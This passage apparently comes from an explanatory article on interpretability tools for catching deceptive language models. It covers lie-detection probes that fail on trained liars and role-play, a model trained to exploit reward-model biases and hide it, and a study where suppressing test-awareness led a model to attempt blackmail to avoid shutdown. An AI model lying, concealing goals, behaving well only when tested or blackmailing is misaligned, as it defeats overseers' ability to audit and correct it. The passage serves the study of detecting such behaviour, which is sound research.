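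These tests used models that researchers had prompted to lie, but models that learn to lie during training are a greater worry. Such models are hard to study because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting their false statements.

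They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals their hidden beliefs. In its reasoning, one model infers that the user is female, and it chooses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but it answers no when the user asks whether it knows their gender. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of lies caught and the percentage of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 50%. The median for a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type fell from 85% on prompted lies to 52% on these models.

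This drop exaggerates how much information the probe lost. Another measure, AUROC, fell from 0.91 to 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. The probe still tended to rank lies as more suspicious, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them from honest answers. The probe also did badly when researchers prompted a model to hide the user's gender, so training was not the only cause. The probe apparently did not generalise to this kind of lie.

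The best detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 82%. Cooney and colleagues warn that this result is partly circular, because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. Their results for prompted lies were more encouraging. Across 31 models, all four of their detectors worked better on more capable models, which may mean that these models represent their own dishonesty more clearly.

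Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a moderately accurate lie detector could help auditors decide where to look, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not just to lying. A safety argument might need much more, such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, which they consider far out of reach for current methods.

### Truth, obedience and role-play

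A probe can fit its training data by detecting something that merely accompanies lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks that the Sun circles the Earth. The data contained 8,916 answers from three models. For every question, the model gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character.

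Some researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if it fits the character the model is playing. But Cooney and colleagues allow that a model playing a role might sincerely adopt the character's belief, in which case its answer is not a lie. Researchers therefore have to specify whose beliefs a lie contradicts before they ask whether a network has the human concept of a lie.

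On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained with Goldowsky-Dill's paired instructions had an AUROC of 0.86. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so the probe could have reached this score by detecting that instruction. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same character instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

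The way the researchers built the training data suggests why. They used true statements after both instructions. A true statement obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to be dishonest, so honesty and obedience coincided in every example. Let h be 1 for honest and −1 for dishonest, and c be 1 for obedient and −1 for disobedient. If the probe's score is

w₁h + w₂c,

then h = c throughout training, and only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the fit. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 fit exactly as well as 0.8 and 0.2. But if a correct answer breaks an instruction and a false one obeys it, the first pair of weights gives the correct answer −0.6 and the false one 0.6, so the probe gets them the wrong way round.

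Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with questions such as 7 + 6, which the model had to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer, 11, in square ones. The probe's AUROC was 0.17, so about 83% of the time it rated the wrong answer in the required brackets as more honest than the correct answer. In two similar tests, the false answer was either the more likely text or matched what a character privately believed. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

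They then trained a new probe on simple facts, including examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 with or without the shared character instruction, and 1.00 on all three special tests. The perfect scores are unsurprising, since they designed the training data with these problems in mind. The result on characters is more informative because the training data contained no flat-earthers or ancient astronomers. It suggests that Llama represents which simple claims are true even when playing someone who denies them, and that a linear probe can find this representation.

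The probe might still depend on correlates that nobody has tested. On a newer model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on characters, so something those tests didn't cover must have caused the failure. The claims were also simple facts with yes-or-no answers, and a model that misleads someone about its plans may do so without stating anything false.

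### Looking for a hidden objective

A goal may be harder to find than a false statement because it need not show in any one answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could discover a model's goal without being told what it was. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to believe that reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to give answers that these biases would favor and to hide that it was doing so.

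Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data. The successful teams used interpretability, searches of the training data and tests of behaviour, so the result doesn't show that interpretability alone was enough. The researchers had also used ordinary English to teach the model about the biases, and a goal that emerged by accident might not correspond so neatly to human words.

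Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, later examined the same model with a new method, the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that a model's current activity makes it more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = the average of ∂(activity in the final layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

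over 1,000 texts. The fraction measures how much a slight change in this layer alters the final one, at the same token and at later tokens. Multiplying a layer's activity by J therefore estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the network's own output step converts the result into a score for every token.

Averaging over many texts is meant to find words the model is ready to use in general, even if it never says them in the current conversation. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model said it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "rugby".

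In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 tokens as it began to answer, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared among the top tokens of a comparison model without the objective. This is good evidence that the model represents something connected with its objective all the time. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. An auditor who did not know the objective might have overlooked "reward" and "bias", since most of the other words listed were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "prompt". Finding the words also does not establish that they drive the model's behaviour. Establishing that would require an intervention.

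### Knowing that it is a test

Gurnee and colleagues did intervene on test awareness. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so developers have begun to look inside models for signs of this recognition. Some publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing representations connected with recognising tests made the model behave somewhat worse.

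Gurnee and colleagues studied this model in a scenario where an executive plans to shut down an AI that has learned of his affair. As the model read the emails, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the patterns for 28 tokens suggesting the scenario was invented, including "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the test 30 times each, with and without those patterns. In its written reasoning, the model identified the scenario as a test in 71% of the normal runs but only 3% of the altered ones. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 normal runs and in 13 (7%) of the altered ones.

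If the intervention had made no difference, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered runs would have been less than 1 in 8,000. The model therefore seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised the test, although in most altered runs it still refused, often on ethical grounds. A developer should not take 0 blackmail attempts in 180 tests as a measure of behaviour outside tests. This conclusion is modest, and it doesn't require the model's concept of a test to match the human one exactly.

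But it depends on what the removed patterns stand for, and a word in the lens can have several meanings. "Fake" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results planted to manipulate it, and when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug after failing to find one. The same word can mark a staged scenario, someone else's fraud or the model's own. Removing its pattern might have affected the model's judgment of the emails as well as its awareness of the test.

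The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. It would miss an idea with no short name, such as those grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, or represent it by the closest human words. At each layer, the part of the activity that the lens captures accounts for at most a tenth of the variation. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through this part, and they suggest that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might not. Finding no worrying words with the lens is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

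Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to the thoughts that people can describe and control, as opposed to the unconscious processing that adjusts their posture. Gurnee and colleagues report several resemblances, including the model's ability to hold a word in mind on request while it copies an unrelated sentence. They also report differences, such as the absence of the feedback loops that many neuroscientists think are important in the brain. An auditor can use the lens even if this comparison is wrong, as long as the dangerous idea would appear in the lens's list.

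### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Interventions are better evidence than probes alone, but researchers can make them fit too easily. Causal abstraction generalises the test for a carry, in which researchers copy activity from one sum into another. Researchers propose an algorithm and a map that matches each of its variables to part of the network's activity. They then swap a variable's value in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, and check whether both give the same output. The score is

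interchange accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps.

Most researchers use linear maps, which read each variable from weighted sums of activations, but the general definition does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, and that for any required output, each layer has some pattern of activity that produces it.

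Under these assumptions, the map can carry out the algorithm instead of the network. Because every input produces distinct activity, a complicated enough map can identify which inputs the swapped pieces came from. It can then set the activity to a pattern that makes the network give the output the algorithm requires. The network would pass the test perfectly even if it had never used any of the algorithm's steps.

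Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the problem using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the same order the second time and uses the result to choose the final name. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. With a linear map, accuracy approached 100% only after the model had been trained.

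A probe for deception could fail similarly. If the probe were powerful enough and the activations preserved the text, it might compute from that text that a statement was false, even if the network had no representation of falsehood.

Restricting the map to linear functions limits its flexibility, but assumes that the network stores concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known non-linear representations of variables that affect a pretrained large language model's behaviour, though it notes that small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but they could miss a concept stored in another way. Linear maps can also be too flexible, since in Sutter and colleagues' experiments one sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

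Testing on new kinds of data is a separate check. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy fell sharply. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on unfamiliar inputs. Another control is to run the same procedure on a network with random weights. If the method finds the algorithm there too, finding it in a trained network is little evidence that the network learned it.

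Researchers can combine these remedies for a concept such as lying. They can train a linear probe on data in which truth does not coincide with obedience or likelihood, then test it on kinds of lie absent from its training data. They can then change the pattern the probe found and check whether the model's honesty changes as expected. A probe that passed would still need testing against models trained to evade it.

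All these tests need examples for which researchers know the right answer, so the problem of the two reporters returns. A plan that fools everyone gets the wrong label in the test set as well as in the training set. Researchers can partly get round this by hiding some information, such as the footage from one of the vault's cameras, from the people who label the training data, and then checking the reporter's answers against it. Unlike a direct translator, a human simulator would repeat the labellers' mistakes. But this tests the reporter only on deceptions that somebody was able to detect.
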